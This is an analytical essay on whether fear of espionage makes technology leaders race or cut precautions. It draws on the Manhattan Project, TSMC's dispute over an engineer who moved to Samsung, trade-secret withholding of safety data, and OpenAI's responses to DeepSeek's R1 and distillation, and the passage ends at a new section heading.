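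A decision made in 1942 shows how a hurried project can take risks. The physicist Arthur Compton began building the first nuclear reactor in a crowded part of Chicago without telling General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, or the committee overseeing the research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they were alarmed when they found out. Groves was eager to proceed, but he and a group of scientists still spent several days checking the plan before deciding that the danger was small. If haste explains Compton's choice, the haste came from fear that a rival would build the bomb first, not from theft.

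### The spying that American leaders missed

Manhattan Project leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to spy on them. According to the Energy Department history, they learned in February 1943 that the Soviets had approached physicists at Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and had some drafted into the army to keep them away from secret work. In 1944 they dismissed several suspects in Chicago. But they missed Fuchs and Hall, and they did not know how much information the Soviet Union had obtained.

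Assadi, following Wellerstein, gives a partial explanation for the failure to stop Soviet spies. Security officials were also trying to keep the Manhattan Project secret from American politicians, because Groves worried that Congress would cut its huge budget or investigate it. This may have drawn effort away from catching spies. The FBI and army intelligence, which shared that job, were also hostile to each other.

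So for four years after the war, the United States was ahead and did not know that its secrets had been stolen. If the security claim is right, it should have behaved like a leader whose secrets were safe. Its work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb, gives some support for this. In April 1946 a secret conference at Los Alamos, with Fuchs present, reviewed the physicist Edward Teller's design for one. The calculations that exposed the design's flaws were not done until 1950, although Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theorists at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews (1990) in an interview for *The H-Bomb* that the necessary data had been available earlier.

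The delay suggests a lack of urgency, since a government that expected a Soviet bomb at any moment would probably have wanted those answers sooner. But it may also have had another cause. Richard Garwin, who designed an experiment to measure one of the crucial quantities, suspected that some people, perhaps including Teller, preferred optimistic assumptions to facts.

### What changed after the exposures

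The first spy to be publicly exposed, early in 1946, was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while working in Canada. The United States was then considering whether to put nuclear technology under international control. Assadi, citing Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, writes that the discovery may have made international control less likely. That summer, Congress also passed a law with strict secrecy rules that cut off even Britain from American nuclear information.

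The United States still presented the Baruch Plan, its proposal for international control, in June 1946, after the exposure. The talks could have failed even without a spy scandal, since American interest was weak and Stalin deeply distrusted the West. May's exposure was probably one influence among several.

Fuchs's exposure in 1950 is more revealing because we can compare its timing with the decision to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 had already set off a debate about whether to build the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed building it, but on 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, urged President Truman in a letter to go ahead. A commission memorandum in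 the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes several scientists as "missionaries for the project".

Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to an article from Oxford University Press, Truman had learned of the confession only days before the deciding meeting. The confession came too late to explain the campaign for the bomb, but it may have helped persuade him. The Communist victory in China a few months earlier also added to the pressure.

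The first order was also fairly limited. In a letter in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, the president told the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work for the commission and the Defense Department to decide. Six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews say the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this second order, and Teller later wrote that Fuchs had an important influence on the decision to proceed. This is plausible, because the pace was still undecided when the public learned about Fuchs. But the Soviet test and the Joint Chiefs' arguments were also reasons for an all-out programme, so nobody can say how much slower the work would have been without the Fuchs case.

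The all-out order fits the prediction that a leader will speed up after discovering a theft. The opposing claim is that the leader will invest less in work that others can steal. But a government that fears a rival's weapon has a strong reason to build its own even if it cannot keep the design secret. A company that invests for profit lacks that reason, so it might respond differently.

The United States also hurried into building a hydrogen bomb before it understood the science. Teller and Wheeler acknowledged in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* in August 1950 that nobody had known whether such a bomb was feasible when the government stepped up the effort that February. By the end of the year, theorists had shown that every important point of the 1946 plan was wrong, according to a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. The design would have needed enormous amounts of tritium, a rare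 form of hydrogen. A reactor that produced one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. The government was careless about cost and feasibility, which is different from cutting safety precautions.

After missing Fuchs for years, Americans now overestimated what he had given away, fearing that it included the hydrogen bomb. He had left Los Alamos in 1946, and Bethe thought that anyone who followed the plans of that time would have failed, as the Americans had. Historians still argue about what the Soviets learned from him about hydrogen bombs, partly because he had filed a joint patent on a related idea with the mathematician John von Neumann.

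Truman's public position on international control hardly changed. On 31 January, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). On 9 February, a week after Fuchs's arrest, he told reporters that he saw no reason to modify the Baruch Plan, according to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter.

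A better opportunity for restraint came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, asked the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test while it sought an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. He also worried about what Soviet scientists could learn from the fallout. The government carried out the test in November. Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris contained evidence of extreme compression, the key to the successful design. He thought the Soviets had probably used this evidence but could not prove it. British scientists told him that they had worked out the same idea from the fallout of a Soviet test in 1955. Moving fast can therefore reveal secrets that security was meant to protect. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model early lets rivals try to distil it sooner.

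### The danger at Oak Ridge

Security can also reduce precautions without affecting the pace of a race. The Manhattan Project compartmentalised information, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. According to a well-known story about Oak Ridge, this rule left workers unaware that storing too much uranium-235 together could start a chain reaction.

The story comes mainly from the physicist Richard Feynman. His colleague Emilio Segrè had visited the plant and reported unsafe storage, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to deal with it. Feynman found the danger was greater than Segrè had realised. Segrè had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through it. Workers were also moving uranium dissolved in water, which slows neutrons and so lets less uranium sustain a chain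 reaction.

Oppenheimer expected resistance. In Feynman's account, quoted in Chemjobber's *Process Wednesday* (2013), Oppenheimer named the technically able people who had to attend the meeting. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they came. According to *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a profile on the website Going Postal, officials at first told Feynman not to tell the workers about the dangers, but let him explain them after he used Oppenheimer's line.

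Other accounts support parts of this. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* says he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he helped engineers work out how to store material without an accidental chain reaction. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, a local tourism article from Explore Oak Ridge, says officials there lacked the latest safety information. The visit and its purpose are fairly certain. The instruction to keep workers uninformed fits how the project worked, but the evidence for it is Feynman's own story, told decades later.

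If he was right, a security rule stopped people from taking an obvious precaution until pressure from Los Alamos won an exception. The same policy failed to limit what Fuchs learned. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, Oppenheimer included him in discussions of every aspect of the bomb, so he knew more than most of his colleagues. Open discussion probably helped the scientists solve problems faster, but it also gave a spy the whole design.

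Keeping the project secret from Congress also removed the kind of outside pressure that tlevin relies on to keep a secure leader careful.

### Would AI espionage raise the risk?

Assadi concludes that AI espionage would probably increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He relies largely on Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which small leads and strong hostility between rivals make races more dangerous. Spying shrinks the lead and shows rivals how close they are, and he expects it to make them more hostile. He therefore thinks people worried about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't care which company wins. He considers Stafford and colleagues' finding that a closer race can sometimes be safer, but expects the added hostility to matter more.

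Assadi has reservations about the remedy. Secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to notice that an AI system is dangerous, and Wellerstein's history suggests that secrecy rules tend to outlast their purpose. Strict vetting could also drive talented researchers from careful projects to less careful ones. He expects stolen ideas to matter less if AI progress comes mostly from building larger models.

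The nuclear case shows a gap in this argument, because a shrinking lead can make the leader less careful only if the leader notices it, and the United States did not notice the theft for years. Likewise, most spying makes the victim more hostile only once it is discovered. Undetected theft might leave the leader calm while helping a possibly reckless rival catch up, which is a separate danger from the one in the security claim.

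A commenter on Assadi's post raised a more basic objection. A leader with a secure lead can relax only if it knows it is ahead, which it cannot know if every project is secret and nobody can spy. The commenter thought such a leader should assume that its rivals are at least level with it and spend as little as it can on safety. The Allies' fear of a German bomb during the Manhattan Project fits this argument well, since they were far ahead without knowing it. The years after 1945 fit it less well, because many American officials assumed that the first Soviet bomb was still years away, even though the United States could not see Soviet progress clearly. Not knowing a rival's progress can therefore lead a country to underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

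One reply pointed out that rivals can hide their methods without hiding their progress. Each would then know the size of the lead without spying, so the only effect of spying would be to shrink the lead. Another comment asked how anyone could get rivals to disclose their progress honestly. This was much the same difficulty that habryka had raised, and the thread did not settle it.

The first commenter also doubted that espionage adds much hostility, because even allies spy on each other. The reply was that governments expect some spying, but finding an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive job probably does increase hostility. Fuchs was such a spy. The commenter's only evidence about companies was personal experience of firms that were furious about industrial espionage but did not seem to compete much differently afterwards.

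## Corporate cases of stolen secrets

Companies may react to theft differently from governments. To use a corporate theft as evidence for the security claim, we need to know what the company lost or feared losing, whether it then changed its pace or its precautions, and what else could explain the change. The case of a leading engineer who left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for Samsung is documented well enough to answer most of these questions.

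### An engineer leaves TSMC for Samsung

TSMC is the largest manufacturer of chips that other companies design. Liang Mong-song was one of its senior researchers for 17 years. He resigned in February 2009, after TSMC passed him over for promotion and moved him to a project on older kinds of chip. In July 2011 he became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI division, which competes with TSMC. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) reconstructs what happened in between from the written judgments in TSMC's lawsuit against him.

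To discourage Liang from joining a competitor, TSMC held back half of the shares he had earned as bonuses, which he would forfeit if he joined a rival within two years. Within months of leaving, he was teaching at a South Korean university that belongs to the Samsung group, and in May 2010 TSMC's head of personnel warned him that he could lose the shares. Liang promised TSMC's managers that he would not join Samsung. They believed him and paid him more than NT$100 million (about US$3 million) for the shares, but he joined Samsung two months after the last payment.

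This sequence roughly dates the change in TSMC's fear of theft. Its managers were suspicious in 2010 but trusted Liang enough to pay him. After July 2011 they no longer did, and they sued late that year.

TSMC feared that Samsung was getting its manufacturing methods. It submitted a report to the court in which outside experts used electron microscopes to compare four generations of chips from TSMC, Samsung and IBM. Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer. Samsung had originally obtained its technology from IBM, and its 65-nanometre chips of 2009 still resembled IBM's. Its next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven important parts of the process that were nearly identical. They thought the two companies' chips would be hard to tell apart by structure alone in the generation after that, which TSMC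 called 16-nanometre and Samsung 14-nanometre.

The report was TSMC's evidence in its own lawsuit. It can show that two companies arrived at the same structure, but not how the second one did so. A chip designer and a professor who read the material for Chen's magazine both thought the suspicion was reasonable. The designer did not believe Samsung could have caught up so fast without inside knowledge.

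The first court ordered Liang not to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff. It let him stay at Samsung because his two-year non-compete agreement had expired, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by a Taiwanese law firm. TSMC appealed with new evidence that Liang was teaching at Samsung's in-house institute, inside the company's factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. In May 2014 the appeal court barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld this in August 2015. No Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired. The result resembles American rulings under the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

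The judges' orders restricted what Liang could do in future, and CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* reports that a court spokesman described them the same way. They did not settle whether he had leaked secrets, although TIPLO's title mentions "leaking" as if they had. Nor did they bind Samsung, which was not a party to the case. TSMC's general counsel said in early 2015 that the company had no plans to sue Samsung, because Samsung was so large that a hasty lawsuit could have unpredictable consequences. The rulings show that the judges took the danger of leaks seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what Samsung received.

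### The night shift

Two months after the appeal ruling, *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014) described a crash programme at TSMC called Night Hawk. More than 400 researchers were working around the clock in three shifts to develop the 10-nanometre generation. They earned 30% more base pay and 50% more in bonuses than their colleagues, and TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, led the team.

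An essay on Business Next, a Taiwanese business site, says that after Samsung took the lead, Chang "lit a fire" under TSMC, which then made a huge research effort to get ahead again. But the writer twice says he cannot be sure how Liang's departure and the court case affected the two companies' work. There are also several reasons to doubt that fear of theft set off the programme.

The declared target was to overtake Intel within two years, and Liu does not mention theft. Chang told shareholders that TSMC was developing the process with a "very important customer", which is an ordinary commercial reason to hurry. At the same meeting, he answered a question about Samsung by saying that TSMC was ahead of Samsung in the previous generation.

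The timing also counts against the idea that fear of theft made TSMC race. If it had, the change should have come soon after July 2011, when Liang joined Samsung, but Liu's report came three years later. In between, TSMC was preparing its 20-nanometre chips, which it began shipping in volume in June 2014. Chang described this work as "two years of meticulous preparation" in TSMC's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2014 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2014), the transcript of a call with investors. Executives want to sound thorough, but we still would not expect such preparation from a company that the discovery had frightened into haste.

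On the same call, Chang gave his own explanation for Samsung's lead. He expected TSMC to have a smaller share of the 16-nanometre market in 2015 than an unnamed "major competitor", clearly Samsung. He said TSMC was late because it had chosen to develop a 20-nanometre process first and started on the 16-nanometre one about a year later, while the competitor had skipped 20 and gone straight to the next generation. Because customers choose a manufacturer about two years before delivery, he was already confident that TSMC would regain the lead in 2016.

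Chang had an obvious motive to present a defeat as a choice. His public remarks are also a poor guide to what he believed. Weeks earlier, he had told shareholders that TSMC was ahead of Samsung in this generation, but by January 2015 he was admitting that it had "fallen a little behind". However, the essay on Business Next supports his account of the decisive step. It says that Samsung was working on a 20-nanometre process when Liang arrived, and that Liang made the company jump directly to 14 nanometres.

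If that is right, Samsung benefited partly from Liang's judgement about which generation to skip. Better protection of TSMC's files would not have prevented this, because an engineer can use good judgement without revealing any secrets. The order barring Liang from Samsung came only after the new process was nearly ready. Samsung began mass production in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC planned to.

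TSMC's spending figures do not show a sudden effort either. *Technology Leadership*, a page of TSMC's annual report, puts research spending at 8% of revenue in 2014, and TSMC gives the same share for 2015. Its research budget therefore rose roughly in line with its sales. However, a rounded percentage could hide a small change, and a company can speed up one project by taking staff from others. EE Times' *TSMC to Start 10nm in 2017, Closing Gap with Intel* reports that TSMC budgeted 11.5% to 20% more for capital spending in 2015 than in 2014. The main reason given is confidence in demand, and capital spending goes largely to factories and machines.

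The crash programme may not have brought the new chips forward. Liu gave 2016 as the date for general production at 10 nanometres, but EE Times later reported that TSMC expected to start in 2017. The delay might have been longer without the night shift, so we cannot work out from these dates how much time it saved. Still, the later date shows why an announced effort is a poor measure of how fast a company actually moves.

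There is much less evidence about precautions. A faulty chip process rarely endangers the public, so the nearest equivalent to AI safety precautions is checking that the process works reliably before selling the chips. Neither Chen nor Liu describes any change in how TSMC did this. A team working three shifts can also run the same tests in fewer days, so a faster project was not necessarily less careful.

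Most plausibly, TSMC sped up because competitors were close or ahead, however they had got there. If Liang did give Samsung the methods that let it catch up, he helped create that close race, and better security might have prevented it. But TSMC would still have been reacting to a lead that had actually shrunk. The security claim is about a firm that still has its lead and hurries because it fears losing it to theft, and TSMC's behaviour between 2011 and 2014 shows no sign of this.

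### Did anyone slow down once protected?

A case would support the security claim if a firm became more confident in its protection and then took longer or tested more. None of the companies discussed here is known to have done this. TSMC's two court victories provide partial tests of the claim.

The appeal ruling of May 2014 gave TSMC all the protection it had asked for, and TSMC was running the night shift soon afterwards. Security and racing therefore rose at nearly the same time, as the opposing claim predicts, but the ruling was too limited to support much of a conclusion. It kept one man from working for one employer for about a year and a half, and it could not recover anything he had already passed on. It also did nothing about Intel. TSMC may also have started planning the night shift before the ruling, since assembling a team of 400 takes more than a few weeks.

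The earlier case involved SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. About ten years before Chen's article, TSMC took apart some of SMIC's products and found them nearly identical to its own. TSMC suspected that a former executive was supplying secrets and sued in the United States for theft and patent infringement. It won a major victory some years later, and Chen writes that SMIC had not been a threat to TSMC since.

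This removed a competitor more thoroughly than any improvement in computer security could. If TSMC had wanted only to be safe from SMIC, it could then have invested less. But in 2014 Chang credited the company's success to "huge investment" in advanced technology over the previous four or five years. TSMC still had to compete with Samsung and Intel, so even this victory did not give it a secure lead. A fair test needs a firm whose only close rival depends on stealing its secrets, and such firms may be rare.

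TSMC's more recent cases show that a theft need not threaten a company's lead. Taiwan made stealing trade secrets a crime in 2013 and added an offence of economic espionage in 2022. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese law magazine, describes two thefts from TSMC that still came to light in 2025. One allegedly involved an American competitor. In the other, prosecutors accused a former TSMC engineer of getting current employees to show him confidential files and photographing them. He had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that supplies some of TSMC's manufacturing equipment. According to the prosecutors, he wanted to improve his new employer's machines so that TSMC would buy more of them for its next generation of chips.

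A supplier that steals secrets to sell its victim better machines does not directly shorten the victim's lead, though it could if it then sold those machines to the victim's competitors. A firm that discovers such a theft has good reason to tighten its security but little reason to hurry. A study that counted all thefts together would therefore mix cases where the security claim predicts that the victim will speed up with cases where it does not.

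### Waymo and Uber

Waymo's lawsuit against Uber is the best-known dispute of this kind in an industry with real safety risks. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued in 2017 over files that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken before he went to work on Uber's cars. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

The security claim is about companies that lose secrets, as Waymo did, but Uber was the company accused of benefiting from the files. Evidence for the claim would have to show that, after discovering the loss, Waymo tested less or launched sooner than it had planned. Faults in Uber's testing are not evidence of this, even if they led to a death.

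The crash may illustrate the earlier worry that whoever takes a technology may not understand it well enough to use it safely. Showing this would require evidence that the car relied on something from Waymo and that Uber's engineers were careless because they had not developed it themselves, since a company can also run a dangerous test programme with its own technology.

### Safety data that firms call trade secrets

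Fear of rivals could also make products less safe without changing how fast anyone develops them. Records of how a product fails often reveal something about how it is made, so a company that wants to keep its methods secret from competitors may withhold the records from people who could prevent harm, including customers and the authorities.

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets for Public Good* (Morten, 2022), a draft law article, describes a 1941 case, drawing on work by the historian John Swann. The Winthrop Chemical Company sold a popular new antibacterial drug, sulfathiazole, and kept its manufacturing process from competitors. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that many of the tablets contained a deadly contaminant. Winthrop had been pressing tablets of two different drugs on machines that stood side by side, so workers could easily mix the drugs up.

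Winthrop resisted publicity and assured the FDA that it could fix the problem quietly. The FDA published the details anyway, including the position of the machines. Winthrop then reformed its process and replaced many of its executives. The FDA introduced the first manufacturing controls for the whole industry, which developed into the rules that drug makers follow today. The FDA never faced legal liability for revealing the company's secrets.

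Part of the benefit of the disclosure was that Winthrop's competitors learned from it too. Knowledge of how a production line can poison people is a spillover that makes every firm's products safer. Security that stopped all spillover would also stop firms from learning from each other's accidents.

Fear of competitors is a less certain explanation for Winthrop's silence. According to the FDA's press release, the company first told its clients that the tablets had a disintegration problem, and it failed to notify the FDA of the contamination. A false explanation to customers protects a company's reputation but does little to protect a manufacturing method. Winthrop probably wanted to protect both, and it would have had its reputation to protect even if no rival could have copied anything.

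*From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) argues that American companies increasingly use trade-secret claims to hide embarrassing information that has little to do with competition. For example, companies have reported figures on employee injuries to the Department of Labor, then called the same figures confidential when journalists asked for them. One company sued a whistleblower for keeping files to report a possible violation of financial law. If companies withhold safety information mainly to avoid embarrassment, making them feel safer from theft will not make them more open.

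Chemical pollution shows the same conflict more clearly. Lyndon (1993), in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*, writes that information about people's exposure to a chemical can be commercially valuable if few people have it, but can help doctors and scientists identify a disease if they can use it freely. She argues that trade-secret law exists to settle disputes between commercial rivals and gives firms no right to withhold exposure information from anyone else. She also argues that innovation doesn't depend on such a right, since a special patent or registration system could protect a firm's investment in a new chemical while leaving the health data open.

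A firm can sometimes maintain both secrecy and safety by giving safety data to a regulator that keeps the data from competitors. American regulators can demand information before approving a product or obtain it through investigations. A firm that trusts a regulator to keep its secrets has little reason to hide a danger from that regulator for fear of rivals. Better security at the regulator could therefore make firms more forthcoming, which is a modest version of the idea that security leads to more care.

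However, confidential access is useful only if the regulator acts on what it learns. After the first of two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) determined that a flight-control system had caused the crash. Boeing and the FAA withheld the system's documentation from pilots' unions, independent experts and Congress on the grounds that it contained trade secrets. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that this secrecy had contributed to the second crash, because pilots and the public did not learn of the design's problems. The committee also criticised the FAA's oversight in general, so secrecy was only one of several failures.

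Morten proposes that regulators share such information with selected people for selected purposes. For example, independent researchers could examine a company's data under legal and technical restrictions that stop competitors from using it. He argues that American regulators already have the legal power to do this, although the FAA says the law forbids it from disclosing companies' proprietary information. He acknowledges that disclosure could weaken incentives across an industry. The proposal therefore depends on the restrictions working, because a firm that expects its data to leak will want to give the regulator as little as it can.

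### Cases that nobody hears about

In all of these thefts, the victim took legal action. TSMC went to court over Liang and SMIC and reported the Tokyo Electron case to prosecutors, and Waymo sued Uber. But we know about these cases largely through the legal action, and a company that responded by quietly speeding up a project would be much harder to find. The cases therefore don't show that companies usually respond to theft only with legal action.

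This selection starts with which thefts victims detect. TSMC built its case against Samsung by comparing chips that anyone could buy and examine under a microscope. A company may never find out if a rival uses its stolen method only internally. Victims who do find out are more likely to complain if they have lost a lot and expect to win. TSMC sued SMIC but not the much larger Samsung.

Journalists and historians further filter which cases we hear about, because they look for the causes of important events. Chen's article appeared eight days after TSMC told investors that it had fallen behind, and the original introduction presents Liang as a big reason for that. If Samsung's new process had failed, his move would have put the same secrets at risk but attracted far less attention.

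The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 companies suffer thefts and ten of them change their plans as a result. If six of those ten cases become public, but only nine of the other 90, we would know of 15 thefts, and the victim would have changed its plans in six of them, or 40%. The true proportion is 10%. These numbers are invented, but public cases will overstate how often thefts change plans whenever thefts that change nothing are less likely to leave a record.

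Published cases of theft may exaggerate how often stolen secrets change a company's plans, but they probably understate how often security affects its precautions. A company that dropped a safety test because it feared a thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and a lawsuit over stolen files would be unlikely to reveal the decision. A company that felt secure and spent an extra month on testing would have nothing to sue over and no news to announce. Published cases may therefore miss most of the changes in care that the security claim predicts.

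## What AI companies have done when they feared theft

AI companies talk more openly about their releases and safety tests than TSMC did about its chip processes, so we can sometimes date what they did after they suspected copying. But the record is short, most accusations of theft come from the companies themselves, and some of the most useful reports rely on unnamed insiders.

### What thieves are known to have taken

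The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025, but it mentions other security breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

In October 2026, hackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The data they accessed included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) says "incomplete models" were exposed in the first breach, early that month. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) instead links the loss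 of datasets and other AI-related data to the second breach, about two weeks later.

These were customers' unfinished models, not the best model of a leading developer. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it, so the thieves probably wanted money rather than an advantage in the AI race. Fireworks responded by cancelling stolen credentials, isolating parts of its network and temporarily switching off some services, including customers' uploads and downloads of training data. These measures added security and slowed the service, but Fireworks had no obvious technical lead to lose.

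In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He had copied most of the files between May 2022 and May 2023, but Google did not find out until the end of 2023. By then, Google had already hurried to release its chatbot Bard in response to the popularity of OpenAI's ChatGPT, so fear of this theft cannot explain its haste.

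In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. As in the TSMC cases, the legal questions were what someone took and who was responsible, not whether the company had changed a release date or dropped a safety test.

### What OpenAI did after DeepSeek's R1

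The best-documented case began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering). R1 competed with OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said R1 had cost far less to build.

A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman downplays impact of DeepSeek*). Two days after that, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, was looking into whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data.

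OpenAI suspected copying and had promised to move faster, as the security claim predicts, but its promise is better evidence of fear of preemption than of fear of theft. Altman's stated reason was that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". He also seemed unworried about distillation, saying on 30 January, "People will distill our models. Whatever, that's fine", and adding that OpenAI had reached R1's level quite some time earlier. He may have been hiding his concern, but R1 would have put pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had built it without help.

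It is also unclear whether OpenAI released anything early. It had said in December that it would launch o3-mini, a small reasoning model, around the end of January, and it did so on 31 January. In a question-and-answer session that day, Altman said the full o3 was "more than a few weeks, less than a few months" away and gave no date for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*. OpenAI released o3 in mid-April, within that range. It may have hurried other products.

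In the same session, Altman said OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shorter lead makes the leader less careful. Ten weeks later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test the safety of its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, a summary on the financial news site Investing.com, says that the newspaper had eight sources and that the tests had become less thorough. Testers of GPT-4 in 2023 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

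This is the clearest report of an AI company taking fewer precautions under pressure, but the pressure it describes came from competition, not theft. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. The testing period could also have shrunk at any time in the two years after 2023, so it may already have been short before R1 appeared. All of these articles repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

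OpenAI also tightened its security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays another Financial Times report, OpenAI was vetting staff more closely and scanning fingerprints at the doors of sensitive laboratories. It had isolated parts of its computer systems from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default. Under a practice called tenting, only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it.

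OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up that work after R1, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. It had already used tenting for o1, which came out before R1. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company denied reacting to any particular breach.

| What OpenAI did | When | Evidence that fear of copying was the cause |
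|---|---|---|
| Promised earlier releases | A week after R1 | Timing only; Altman pointed to a new competitor |
| Released o3-mini | 11 days after R1 | None; OpenAI had announced the date before R1 |
| Shortened safety tests | Between 2023 and April 2025 | Timing only; the reports point to competition |
| Tightened security | From 2024, faster after R1 | Unnamed insiders made the link; OpenAI denied reacting to a specific breach |

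Reports link only the change in security to copying. If OpenAI feared theft in early 2025, the response we can trace to that fear was to protect its work better, not to hurry.

OpenAI was therefore becoming more secure at roughly the time it was reportedly testing less. This seems to count against the claim that better security makes companies race less, but fear could have caused both the new security and the shorter tests. A company that tightens its security because it has become more afraid may stay afraid while the work is under way. The new measures also did little about distillation, which a rival can do as an ordinary customer.

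The opposing claim fits the evidence no better. It predicts that a company will invest less in work that is easy to copy, but Altman said in January that the cost of building the most advanced models would keep rising and that the industry needed more infrastructure. The $40 billion funding round that *Hot Take* found puzzling came two months after OpenAI publicly said it suspected DeepSeek of copying, so the suspicion did not deter investors.

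### Fear of distillation can delay a release

A rival can distil only a model it can use, so a company that fears distillation has a reason to release later, or to release less. Holding a model back gives no protection against theft of its weights, because a thief can take weights that the company has never released.

In January 2025, OpenAI said that its countermeasures against theft included "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released" models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally*. It also hid most of its models' step-by-step reasoning, which rivals could have used as training data. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said that showing all of it "leads to competitive distillation", as quoted in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025).

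This is direct evidence that fear of copying changes what a company releases, because OpenAI gave that reason itself. But the effect is the opposite of the one in the security claim, since fear made OpenAI hold something back. With a perfect defence against distillation, it would have one less reason to be cautious about releases. However, holding back for this reason is not the same as taking care, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one and may not run any more safety tests in the meantime.

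Competition soon led OpenAI to share more. R1 showed its full reasoning, and Weil said OpenAI would show much more of its own because users wanted it. OpenAI also reconsidered its policy on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It had given copying by Chinese firms as one reason not to release any, according to Fortune (2025), but by April 2025 it was planning one, and it released two that August. OpenAI may still have cared about theft, since a company can release a weaker model without giving away its lead, as Google does with its smaller Gemma models. But it was willing to accept more copying to compete for users.

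The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic warned that distillation lets competitors gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time needed to develop them independently. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a letter of 12 February that Chinese firms were reaching its models through third-party services to get round its restrictions. It also said their methods had advanced from copying the models' reasoning to combining several kinds of training.

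The figures come from the accusers, who had a reason to stress the threat because they were asking governments and other companies for help. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much time the rivals saved, which matters for the length of a lead. Anthropic publicly called for quick, coordinated action by companies and policymakers. We cannot infer from this request for more protection whether Anthropic then sped up or tested less.

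### A promise to pause that depends on a lead

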